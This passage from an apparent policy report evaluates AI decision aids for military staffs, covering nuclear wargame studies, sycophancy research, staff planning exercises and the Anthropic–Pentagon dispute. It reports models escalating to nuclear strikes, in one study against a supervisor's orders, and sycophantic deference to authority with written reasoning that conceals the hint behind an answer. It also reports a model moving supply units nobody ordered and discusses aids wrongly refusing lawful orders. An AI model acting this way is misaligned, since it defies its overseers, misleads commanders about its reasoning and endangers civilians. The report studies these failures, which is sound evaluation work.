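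In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

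For a military staff, the most relevant result is how GPT-5.2's play changed under deadlines. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest escalation step in each game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Still, a buyer who tests an aid only without deadlines could miss how it behaves when time is short.

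A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, shows how much the rules contributed to the violence. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the game's accident rule had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. The game made 46 such replacements. Two of them turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, and Gemini chose the only other all-out war itself. The critique is right that these outcomes are weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 would choose, but the accident rule doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 had already climbed to steps 725 and 950.

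Other newer models have shown similar behavior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the study's simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, but nobody appears to have published the same tests on them.

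### Models and officers on the same battles

Analyzing a battle is closer to a staff's job than choosing whether to start a nuclear war. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) tested three models and six officers (two lieutenants, two captains and two colonels) on ten battles. Names, dates and places were removed so that nobody could answer from memory. Participants analyzed each side's position, planned its moves, then adapted the plan to a setback such as a supply failure. Annotators checked the answers against about 30 facts per battle. Each answer's F1 score combines how many of those facts it included with how few false claims it made, and a perfect score is 1.

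| Participant | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Best officer (a captain) | 0.893 |
| Colonels, average | 0.879 |
| Captains, average | 0.877 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| ChatGPT-o3 | 0.865 |
| Lieutenants, average | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

In a detailed comparison on one battle, the officers were better at reading terrain, while Claude was better at tracing how one event would lead to others. Raters also gave Claude high marks for simulating a debate among specialists, which 2024 models had done badly. Newer models may be better at this, but the raters judged how well the debate covered competing priorities, not whether the speakers truly disagreed.

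The scores are weak evidence that models match colonels. With only two officers at each rank, one strong captain can change an average, and Doumanas and colleagues ran no significance tests. They ran each model five times on every battle but scored only the fifth run. In one passage they say they chose that run in advance, and in another that they chose it because its reasoning was the most complete and coherent. If the second explanation is right, they compared the officers' answers with model answers selected for quality.

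The battles also came from a company that sells miniature wargames. Several never took place, such as a 1977 clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany, so a scenario writer had invented their correct outcomes. Every participant named the right winner in all ten battles, so the test could not distinguish good judgment from poor on who would win, which is what a commander would care about most.

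### Sycophancy and how researchers measure it

Sycophancy is a form of inconsistency in which a model's answer shifts toward the opinion of the person asking, even though the evidence stays the same. Training probably encourages it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an analysis in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of a good rating.

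Sycophancy is commonly defined as a model favoring the user's beliefs over the truth, a definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues. A staff often can't apply this definition because nobody yet knows the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a more practical one, under which a model is sycophantic if it shifts toward a cue from the user, such as a stated belief or a claim to expertise, at the expense of sound judgment.

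According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers usually either vary the user's stated view and compare the answers, or let the model answer first and then push back. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* collects several results from such tests, and a newer study adds figures on authority:

- **Pushback:** in a 2023 experiment, all ten models performed worse after a user challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?"
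- **A suggested answer:** in another 2023 study, hinting at a wrong option lowered accuracy on hard problems by as much as 36 percentage points.
- **Taking sides:** across 11 models, the answer supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases.
- **Authority:** *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested five models with wrong claims from authority figures. Moving the claim from the start of the prompt to the end made models defer to it more often, by up to 9.9 points. Several authorities had more influence than one.

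The study of suggested answers also found that models' written reasoning justified the wrong option without mentioning the hint. This weakens the IAPS memo's proposed safeguard of readable logs of a model's reasoning. An inspector could read a sensible argument for a strike without learning that a general's opinion had produced it.

The finding about several authorities suggests that if a general at a headquarters voices an opinion and two staff officers repeat it in their notes, a model may respond as if all three had reached it independently.

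A buyer can't use these figures to judge how sycophantic a current aid is. The 2023 experiments used models that developers have long since replaced, and the questions had nothing to do with military work. Nobody appears to have published a version with ranks and intelligence reports. It would need to cover at least two situations, because *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agreement with the user from deference to a cited source. In the first, a general types the question. In the second, a captain types it and adds that the general is sure of the answer.

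### The same evidence with and without a general's opinion

Suppose an aid has the file on the old building, including the informant's recent report that officers still use it. An analyst asks how likely it is that the building is still a command post. In a second version of the question, a general adds, "I have decided to strike it tonight." In a third, the general has decided to take it off the target list.

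A tester then adds an equally strong report to the file, saying that civilians now use the building, and repeats all three versions. The table shows how an imaginary sycophantic aid might answer.

| Who asks | Original file | File with the civilian report |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, no opinion stated | 92% | 74% |
| General who has decided to strike | 97% | 96% |
| General who has decided to drop the target | 80% | 60% |

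*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides good behavior into two parts, both of which can be checked in this table. Pressure independence means the answer stays the same whatever an authority asserts, so the figures in each column should match. Evidence responsiveness means the answer changes when the evidence does, so every row should fall by 18 points, as the analyst's does. The aid fails both tests for the general who wants to strike, because its estimate starts too high and the civilian report barely lowers it.

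The step from 92 to 97 percent crosses the 95 percent threshold from the earlier example, so the analyst would get a request for a new image and the general would not. The aid's odds rose from about 11.5 to 1 to about 32 to 1. It treated the general's decision like a new report that was almost three times as likely to appear if the building were still in use as if it were not.

A general may know something that isn't in the file, so it could be reasonable for the aid to change its estimate somewhat. The test prompt should therefore specify that the general has seen only the same file as the aid. In real use, the aid should ask what the general's view is based on before changing its estimate.

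A tester also has to repeat each version of a question many times, because models can give different answers to identical questions and a single changed answer proves little. If an aid changes its answer in 20 percent of neutral repeats and 25 percent of repeats that include a general's opinion, the opinion accounts for only about five percentage points.

An aid can give every user the same number and still be sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists subtler forms of sycophancy, including leaving out an unwelcome caveat and matching the user's certainty. An aid might tell both officers "92 percent" but mention only to the analyst that nobody has confirmed the entry for ten years. A tester would have to compare the warnings as well as the figures.

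An aid can support the general without being sycophantic. For example, it could start drafting the strike order without changing its 92 percent estimate or withdrawing its request for a check.

### What carries over to staff work

The most obvious objection to the wargames is that playing a president is a different task from advising one. This objection applies much more to some of the tests than to others.

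| Test | Newest models | The model's role | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 2.0 | Leader of an invented country | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-4o | A team that advises the president | 48 expert teams |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Adviser to the president | None |
| Jensen and colleagues, foreign policy | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Adviser to a government | None |
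| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear policy | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Adviser to a government | None |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Leader of a nuclear power | None |
| Doumanas and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Battle analyst and planner | Six officers |

Even the models that acted as advisers in these tests mostly answered questions about national strategy, such as whether to threaten war. A military staff more often asks whether a bridge will bear a tank or whether a building is still in use. How often a model launches nuclear strikes in a simulation is poor evidence of how it would rank a target list. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes somewhat closer to staff work by adapting Rivera's design to measure legal risk and moral harm.

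Wording and rules also affect the results. In Payne's games, the leaders' profiles included a taste for risk, and some scenarios instructed a model to press its advantage because the opportunity might not return. In the nuclear questionnaire, sentences about threats to national survival and nuclear strikes raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by up to 8.3 points. Prompts can also encourage caution. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a June 2026 wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO attachés and senior officers, using a prompt that made it weigh the risks of escalation.

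A fixed list of options also distorts models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options had not included. Likewise, if a planning aid had to choose among three listed courses of action, staff might not learn that it would have recommended a fourth.

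These rates are therefore not fixed properties of a model. A military product with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave better or worse than the plain model. But the sensitivity is itself a problem, because a tired officer can unknowingly change the advice by how they phrase a question.

Present evidence has not shown that language models are more warlike than the officers they would advise. People escalate too, so the models' behaviour needs to be compared with theirs. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier wargames in which people acted more cautiously, but those games differed from the ones the models played. Payne describes the Taiwan experiment as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but its results were mixed, and the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses historical crises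 since 1945 as a baseline for the behaviour of eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland.

The evidence that models are inconsistent is much stronger. The tests compare a model's answers with one another, so they need no human baseline or agreed score for aggression. Inconsistency appeared in free-text answers in 2024 and in multiple-choice answers from newer models in 2026. Human experts also disagree, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did about the meaning of "serious possibility", but Kent discovered this by asking several people. An officer who asks an aid a question once gets one fluent answer, with no sign that the next might be different.

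Differences between models also remain informative despite the objections, since every model in a test faced the same prompts and rules. A headquarters that changes vendors may therefore get different advice. Good behavior on one subject doesn't guarantee good behavior on another. GLM and Gemini both declined arms-control cooperation about 70 percent of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful in crises. A unit can't infer from a good score on a crisis test that an aid will handle the unit's target folders well.

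The sycophancy experiments are the easiest to relate to a headquarters, because the model has the same role in both, answering a person's questions. Their weakness is their subject matter, since none of them uses real staff questions. An experiment that did would be much cheaper to run than a wargame.

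## Staff exercises with AI planning tools

In staff exercises, officers ask the questions that come up in a headquarters. Since 2024, American staff colleges, a combat brigade and the Air Force have tried planning with AI tools. These trials are more realistic than the laboratory experiments but much less controlled, and the people who ran them usually wrote up the results.

### Trials at the Command and General Staff College

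The US Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, trains mid-career officers for staff work. Most of its trials used Vantage, a Palantir platform where users can give a language model custom instructions and a library of orders and doctrine.

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes the most direct comparison. Fourteen students analyzed a mission by the usual method in about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. Two students with AI agents did it in two hours (four person-hours), half of which they spent setting up the agents.

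The pair's briefing scored 60 percent "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on graphics. The intelligence part scored only 30 percent because the agent could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but could not draw them. Risk assessments were also missing, which the article attributes to the agents' instructions. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human staff's work, so the scale could not credit improvements, although the article describes the AI-written mission statement as clearer. The scale also could not reveal mistakes that both teams made.

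In a wargame on November 12, 2025, a language model determined the outcome of each turn for two groups of 16 officers. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), the two groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two each. Each group with AI therefore averaged between two and five times as many turns. In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed.

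The officers also had to correct the model repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvos, adjusted optimistic loss estimates, and stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move.

Another group at the college, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, found that the model favored friendly forces when the prompt listed every friendly action in detail. The officers thought the results were more realistic when the prompt gave only the main effort and key tasks.

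In one turn of that game, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the friendly force would keep 75 percent of its strength and the enemy 40 percent. The officers thought this too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model cited full air and artillery support. The officers had assumed, without noticing, that this support would achieve little. When they reran the turn, the estimate of friendly strength fell to 70 percent with weak air support, 65 percent with weak artillery and 55 percent with both.

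The article concludes that the model's logic was sound. In the reruns, the estimate moved in the right direction when the facts changed, but nobody had an independent figure to check the 75 percent against. More usefully, the disagreement exposed an assumption the staff had never written down.

The college also used AI to play a higher headquarters. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as a division staff, while one medical officer with little targeting experience used a model to produce the corps's updates and damage reports. Summaries averaged 20 pages, compared with rarely more than three in earlier years. By the third day, the model was forecasting enemy moves five days ahead, but it was also writing reports about the enemy, so a forecast that came true would be weak evidence of skill. The article warns of "voluminous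 but shallow products".

The output closest to what a commander needs came from a group that had no intelligence officer. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how the group gave Claude 40 successive reports and asked which of five plans the enemy was following. Claude rated one plan at 60 to 65 percent and another at 30 to 35 percent, listed the evidence for each, and explained why the enemy's bridging equipment did not fit the plan it rated most likely. The students gave that equipment more weight than Claude did, and they let Claude's assessment continue unchanged as a standing second opinion.

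The report labeled the remaining plans "denied" while still giving them a chance of up to 5 percent, which could mislead a hurried reader. Noll and McConnell do not report which plan the enemy was following, so nobody can score the forecast.

### Where officers chose to use the tools

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students could use a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) used surveys and the vendor's usage data and found that students used the model most in mission analysis and less in later steps. Chapa and Cantu attribute this to the open-ended thinking that early planning requires. Students who kept using the tool later on gave its answers higher ratings, but they may have kept using it because it already worked well for them.

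Students also used the model more when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was keener to consult it when playing a supply or information planner. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found the answers redundant. They also tended to ask one another first. Turning to the model for a quick introduction to an unfamiliar subject is sensible, but it means that officers rely on the model most where they are least able to spot a wrong detail.

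A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division drew a similar line between tasks. It spent a year building language models into every staff section, then used them in an April 2026 exercise against a live opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* that the staff could send a warning order, which gives units early notice of a mission, less than half an hour after receiving the division's order. Battalions finished their defensive orders 72 hours ahead of time and used the extra time to rehearse and build obstacles. AI also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days.

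The brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action because, Bell said, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", but he thought they could help test options that officers had developed. This is one commander's account, without scores or a comparison brigade, but it deserves weight because he had a year's experience and was otherwise enthusiastic about the tools.

### Terrain and space

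Mission analysis suits a language model because most of the answers are in the documents. The order states the tasks and limits, and an officer can check the model's list against it. A course of action also depends on how ridges, rivers, roads and enemy positions are positioned relative to one another. An officer can see much of this on a map, while a model working from text has to reconstruct it from place names and coordinates.

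The officers in the November wargame worked around the problem by laying a lettered grid over the map and giving the model each unit's square. The grid helps a model track positions, but a square's label does not show that a ridge blocks the way to the next square. In a separate project, described in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial Palantir tool to draft battalion plans. The tool produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent and its graphics were poor.

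COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's experimental planner, has had the most precise test. Goecks and Waytowich (*COA-GPT*, 2024) gave GPT-4 models a mission to cross a river and seize an objective in a version of the video game StarCraft II. Each variant of the planner produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. The best variant's average score was 3.4 percent below that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

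Several features of the test make that gap hard to interpret:

- The model took seconds to write a plan but gave each unit one order at the start. The expert could redirect units throughout the game.
- Two rounds of human comments improved the plans. One comment specified which unit should take a particular bridge and how to divide the others, so a person had supplied part of the solution.
- Losing a friendly unit cost ten points, and destroying an enemy unit earned ten. A plan could trade units one for one without lowering its score, and COA-GPT did suffer more friendly losses than the other methods.
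- Most of the enemy force stayed in fixed positions.

Before humans made any comments, the text-only version beat earlier AI methods, but the version that also received a map image did no better than those methods. Having a map therefore did not guarantee that the model could use it well.

In July 2026, the Army took COA-GPT to a large field experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders could now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. This could reduce misunderstandings about what a commander wants, but it would not by itself improve how the model handles terrain. The laboratory says it aims to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. Its announcement, issued during the experiment, contains no measured results.

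### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more figures on speed than anyone else. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The series began in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. A related experiment, MASH, linked three tools in a chain in May 2026.

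| Experiment | People without AI | With AI tools | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | Seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people, according to the Air Force |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Disputed |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |
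| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time, by one captain's account | No figure released |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figure released | No figure released | No figure released |

Officials described the quality of DASH 2's output very differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* described the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans would not work, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the contrast between the general's caution and the press release's enthusiasm.

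Both descriptions could be accurate, since people make errors too. The number of options is a separate difficulty. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case in the official account, 70 percent of recommendations were valid. At that rate, a crew would have to find and discard about 90 bad options for every problem.

The most impressive result came from DASH 3, which Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, and the tools had to allow for fuel, risk and routes. The result compares the best tool with typical human performance, and the Air Force has not released the other tools' scores. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform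 human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the crews' normal training, one participant was an airman with two years' training, and everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had reworked all of it so its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The result also does not show that developers fixed the kind of error seen in DASH 2. The simulation in DASH 3 did not fully include weather, so organizers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

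DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports that in MASH, one tool identified possible targets, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third wrote courses of action. The Air Force has not reported whether doubts about an identification were passed from one tool to the next. The latest DASH experiment, dated from a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH* (Henley), also measured operators' workload. The article reports the researchers' conclusion that good tools can free up operators' attention, but it gives no numbers.

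### How a plausible plan fails

One wrong detail can make a plan useless. Suppose a plan depends on 20 details, such as fuel, range, sensors and timing, and an AI tool gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 details will be right in about 67 percent of plans (0.98^20). A reviewer who checks three random details in a plan will usually find nothing wrong, even though about a third of plans contain a mistake that could make them fail.

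The same arithmetic applies to people. If each plan had 20 details, an error rate of only 3.6 percent per detail would be enough to leave the DASH 3 crews with 48 percent viable plans. The best tool's 97 percent would require an error rate of about 0.15 percent. Software that keeps every figure in memory has an advantage, but only for details its developers included.

In an exercise at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf (*AI Command and Staff*, 2026) observed a team of officers planning with Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran on GPT-4o. Organizers at first discouraged the team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked for a plan. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, which the players realized only 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the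 team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

### Narrowed options and lost skill

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the first recommendation anchored the team, meaning the officers kept adjusting it instead of starting afresh. This is the most direct evidence that an early AI recommendation can narrow the options a staff considers, but they call it anecdotal. They also do not compare the team with one given an equally flawed plan by a colleague, which might have had the same effect.

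Their other example is weaker. In a crisis exercise on July 1, 2025, about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor GPT-4o mentioned Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention either. A single omission that the students also made cannot establish Wilcox and Metcalf's inference that generative AI, by design, cannot reason about the unprecedented. The exercise does show that an aid working from the same file as the staff may miss the same things.

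Some trials suggest the opposite. The fuel shortage and the hidden assumption about air support both widened what officers considered. The report on the November wargame says that its AI-assisted groups identified 40 percent more risks and branches than the others, but it does not explain how these were counted. The number of options in DASH is also weak evidence of breadth, because 300 solutions to one problem may be small variations on the same idea. No trial measured how much the options differed.

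There is even less evidence that officers lose skill by using these aids. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026) draw on Aristotle to argue that people acquire practical judgment by exercising it, so officers who routinely defer to an aid will lose some of that judgment even if the aid improves their decisions. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements. The article on mission analysis argues, also without data, that relieving officers of routine drafting could instead sharpen their judgment. To settle the question, researchers would have to test officers without the aid before and after months of use, but most of these trials lasted from a few hours to two weeks.

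### Optimistic and skeptical readings

| Question | Optimistic reading | Skeptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two students did in two hours what took 14 students five | The pair's briefing lacked usable graphics and risk assessments |
| Quality | The best tool in DASH 3 had twice the crews' rate of viable plans | The crews faced unfamiliar problems, and the winner had prepared the data |
| Human checks | Officers caught the model's optimistic results and corrected them | Nobody knows how many errors they missed |
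| Time gained | The brigade's battalions used it to rehearse | A staff could use it to approve more plans with less thought |

There is good evidence that AI tools save time in drafting and sorting text, where several units independently report large savings. Skepticism is more justified about the quality of plans, because so few trials scored it. The published time savings also don't always account for time spent checking the output. In the November wargame, officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate accounts of 800 to 1,200 words, which would take most people three to five minutes to read. They may have read the text before meeting, but the article does not describe a fuller check.

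Some of the skeptical evidence comes from models that developers have since surpassed. The War College team used GPT-4o, two of the Fort Leavenworth trials used models similar to GPT-4.1, and the COA-GPT paper used GPT-4 models. Even among these older models, limits on how much text a model could handle had begun to ease. Officers in the November wargame had to re-enter background when their model reached its limit of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), but another group at the college used a model with a limit of a million. DASH 3 also showed that purpose-built tools can plan routes. But nobody appears to have repeated the staff trials on the newest general models, so it is unclear whether Bell's objection about terrain still applies to them.

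### Who took part and who judged

| Exercise | Users of the AI | Compared with | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis, Fort Leavenworth | 2 students | 14 students | Not stated |
| November wargame, Fort Leavenworth | 32 officers | Other student groups | Unnamed senior observers |
| Prompt trial, Fort Leavenworth | One student staff | Two styles of prompt | The participants |
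| Higher headquarters, Fort Leavenworth | Instructors supporting 61 students | Earlier years | The instructor who wrote the article |
| Enemy forecast, Fort Leavenworth | One student group | Nobody | The participants |
| Marine college | A small number of students | Earlier and later planning steps | The students |
| War College | One team | Nobody | The researchers |
| 101st Airborne | One brigade | Its usual practice | Its commander |
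| COA-GPT, 2024 | No staff | One expert and earlier AI methods | The game's score |
| DASH 3 | Tools from seven teams | Crews from three countries | The Air Force |

Nobody reports randomly assigning officers to plan with or without AI, or having judges score the plans blind. Many of the judges had built, taught or promoted the method they were judging, as happened with the staffing claims from Scarlet Dragon. Even Scale AI, which sells Donovan, acknowledges that AI wargaming has produced "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence".

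Only the brigade faced a live opponent that was trying to defeat it. In the Fort Leavenworth wargames, a language model decided how well a plan worked, so a plan could succeed by suiting the model's assumptions about war. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, as saying in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". That matters for decision aids because they most need to express doubt when reports are missing, late or false. Noll and McConnell's group instructed Claude to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory, but none of these exercises scored whether a tool asked at the right moments.

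## When a decision aid should defer, object or refuse

Evaluators must decide when an aid should speak up before they can score whether it does so at the right moments. Armed forces settled much of this question long ago for human staff officers.

### What doctrine asks of officers

A staff officer should give the commander candid advice before a decision, even if it's unwelcome, and then carry out the decision in good faith. Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1989 to 1993, told subordinates that loyalty meant giving him their honest opinion during the debate and then executing his decision as if it were their own.

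Some headquarters also have a red team, a small group that challenges the staff's assumptions and argues the enemy's side. Its members can raise doubts that would be awkward coming from a junior planner, because disagreeing is their job.

The military lawyer has a similar license on legal questions. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and American targeting doctrine calls for consulting them during planning and execution. The commander makes the decision, but American law entitles a command's lawyer to communicate directly with the lawyers at the headquarters above, so the commander can't easily suppress a legal objection.

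Refusal is reserved for extreme cases. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys an order risks punishment if it turns out to have been lawful. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys such an order cannot use it as a defense if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was unlawful. A US military appeals court applied that test in 1973 to Lieutenant William Calley, who had been convicted of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam.

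### What carries over to a machine

Candor should carry over easily from staff officers to AI aids, since an aid has no promotion to lose, but sycophancy can suppress it just as ambition can in an officer. Loyal execution carries over too, but a commander can't assume it, so someone has to compare the order the aid drafted with the decision the commander made.

An aid can also red-team plans at any hour. However, a model attacking its own plan may overlook the same problem it overlooked when writing it, and when models simulated advisers in the Taiwan wargame, those advisers agreed too readily. It would be sensible to run the red team on a different vendor's model.

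An aid can find a legal rule or point out a missing fact, but nobody can discipline it for bad legal advice, so it shouldn't replace the lawyer. The lawyer's separate channel is worth copying. An aid can send a serious warning to the lawyer and the planner at the same time.

The duty to refuse is the hardest to transfer to a machine. Officers can be punished for wrongly disobeying an order and for obeying an obviously criminal one, and both risks make them think carefully. A machine faces neither risk, so its refusals need to be based on a list of cases that accountable people agreed on beforehand.

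Copying the same aid into every headquarters creates another difficulty. Suppose 50 headquarters receive the same lawful order, and each staff has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing it. On average, one headquarters stalls while the others carry on. If all 50 use one aid with a shared flaw, there could instead be a 2 percent chance that they all stall together. The average number of wrong refusals is the same, but the second pattern could lose a battle. A shared failure to object is just as dangerous, because a neighboring headquarters with the same aid would provide no independent check. (Models' answers vary between runs, so real copies would not behave quite so uniformly.)

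If every headquarters relies on the same model, they could plausibly all make the same mistake. Anthropic's models powered Maven's language features, and CSIS quotes Under Secretary of War Emil Michael complaining that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor". Michael was explaining why that vendor was hard to replace, but using several models would also reduce the risk of a shared mistake.

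### Any lawful instruction

The Pentagon holds that military AI should be available for anything the law permits. A January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background to the dispute that followed. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

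The best argument for this position is democratic accountability. Congress, the courts and an elected president set limits on the armed forces, and voters can replace the politicians, but the company that writes a model's terms of service is unelected. Commanders may also have secret intelligence that explains an order that looks strange based on the model's inputs alone.

That is a good case against private vetoes, but it doesn't settle how an aid should behave. In targeting, the staff is often still trying to work out whether an instruction is lawful. A strike on the building on the old target list may be lawful if it is still a command post and unlawful if a clinic has moved in, yet the order reads the same in both cases. An aid that carried out every lawful instruction would still need to point out that nobody had confirmed the entry for ten years, and an "any lawful use" clause doesn't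 forbid that.

### Limits set by the developer

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. When the department demanded that the company remove all restrictions, it agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's best argument rests on its knowledge of the product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that the proposals came from the company's "understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Similarly, an aircraft maker sets a maximum load whether or not the law forbids overloading.

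Neither restriction appears to cover a decision aid whose recommendations a person approves. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation, but Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The best-known dispute over limits on military AI therefore provides little guidance on how an aid should handle a target list.

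The restrictions also existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. Michael also complained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. A commander who had to call a vendor during an operation would have good reason to object, but officials and a company can agree on exceptions in peacetime.

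#### The "supply chain risk" label

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

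In California, District Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under one statute was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. In Washington, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The California ruling remained in effect.

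Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the label is unlawful under one statute and valid under another.

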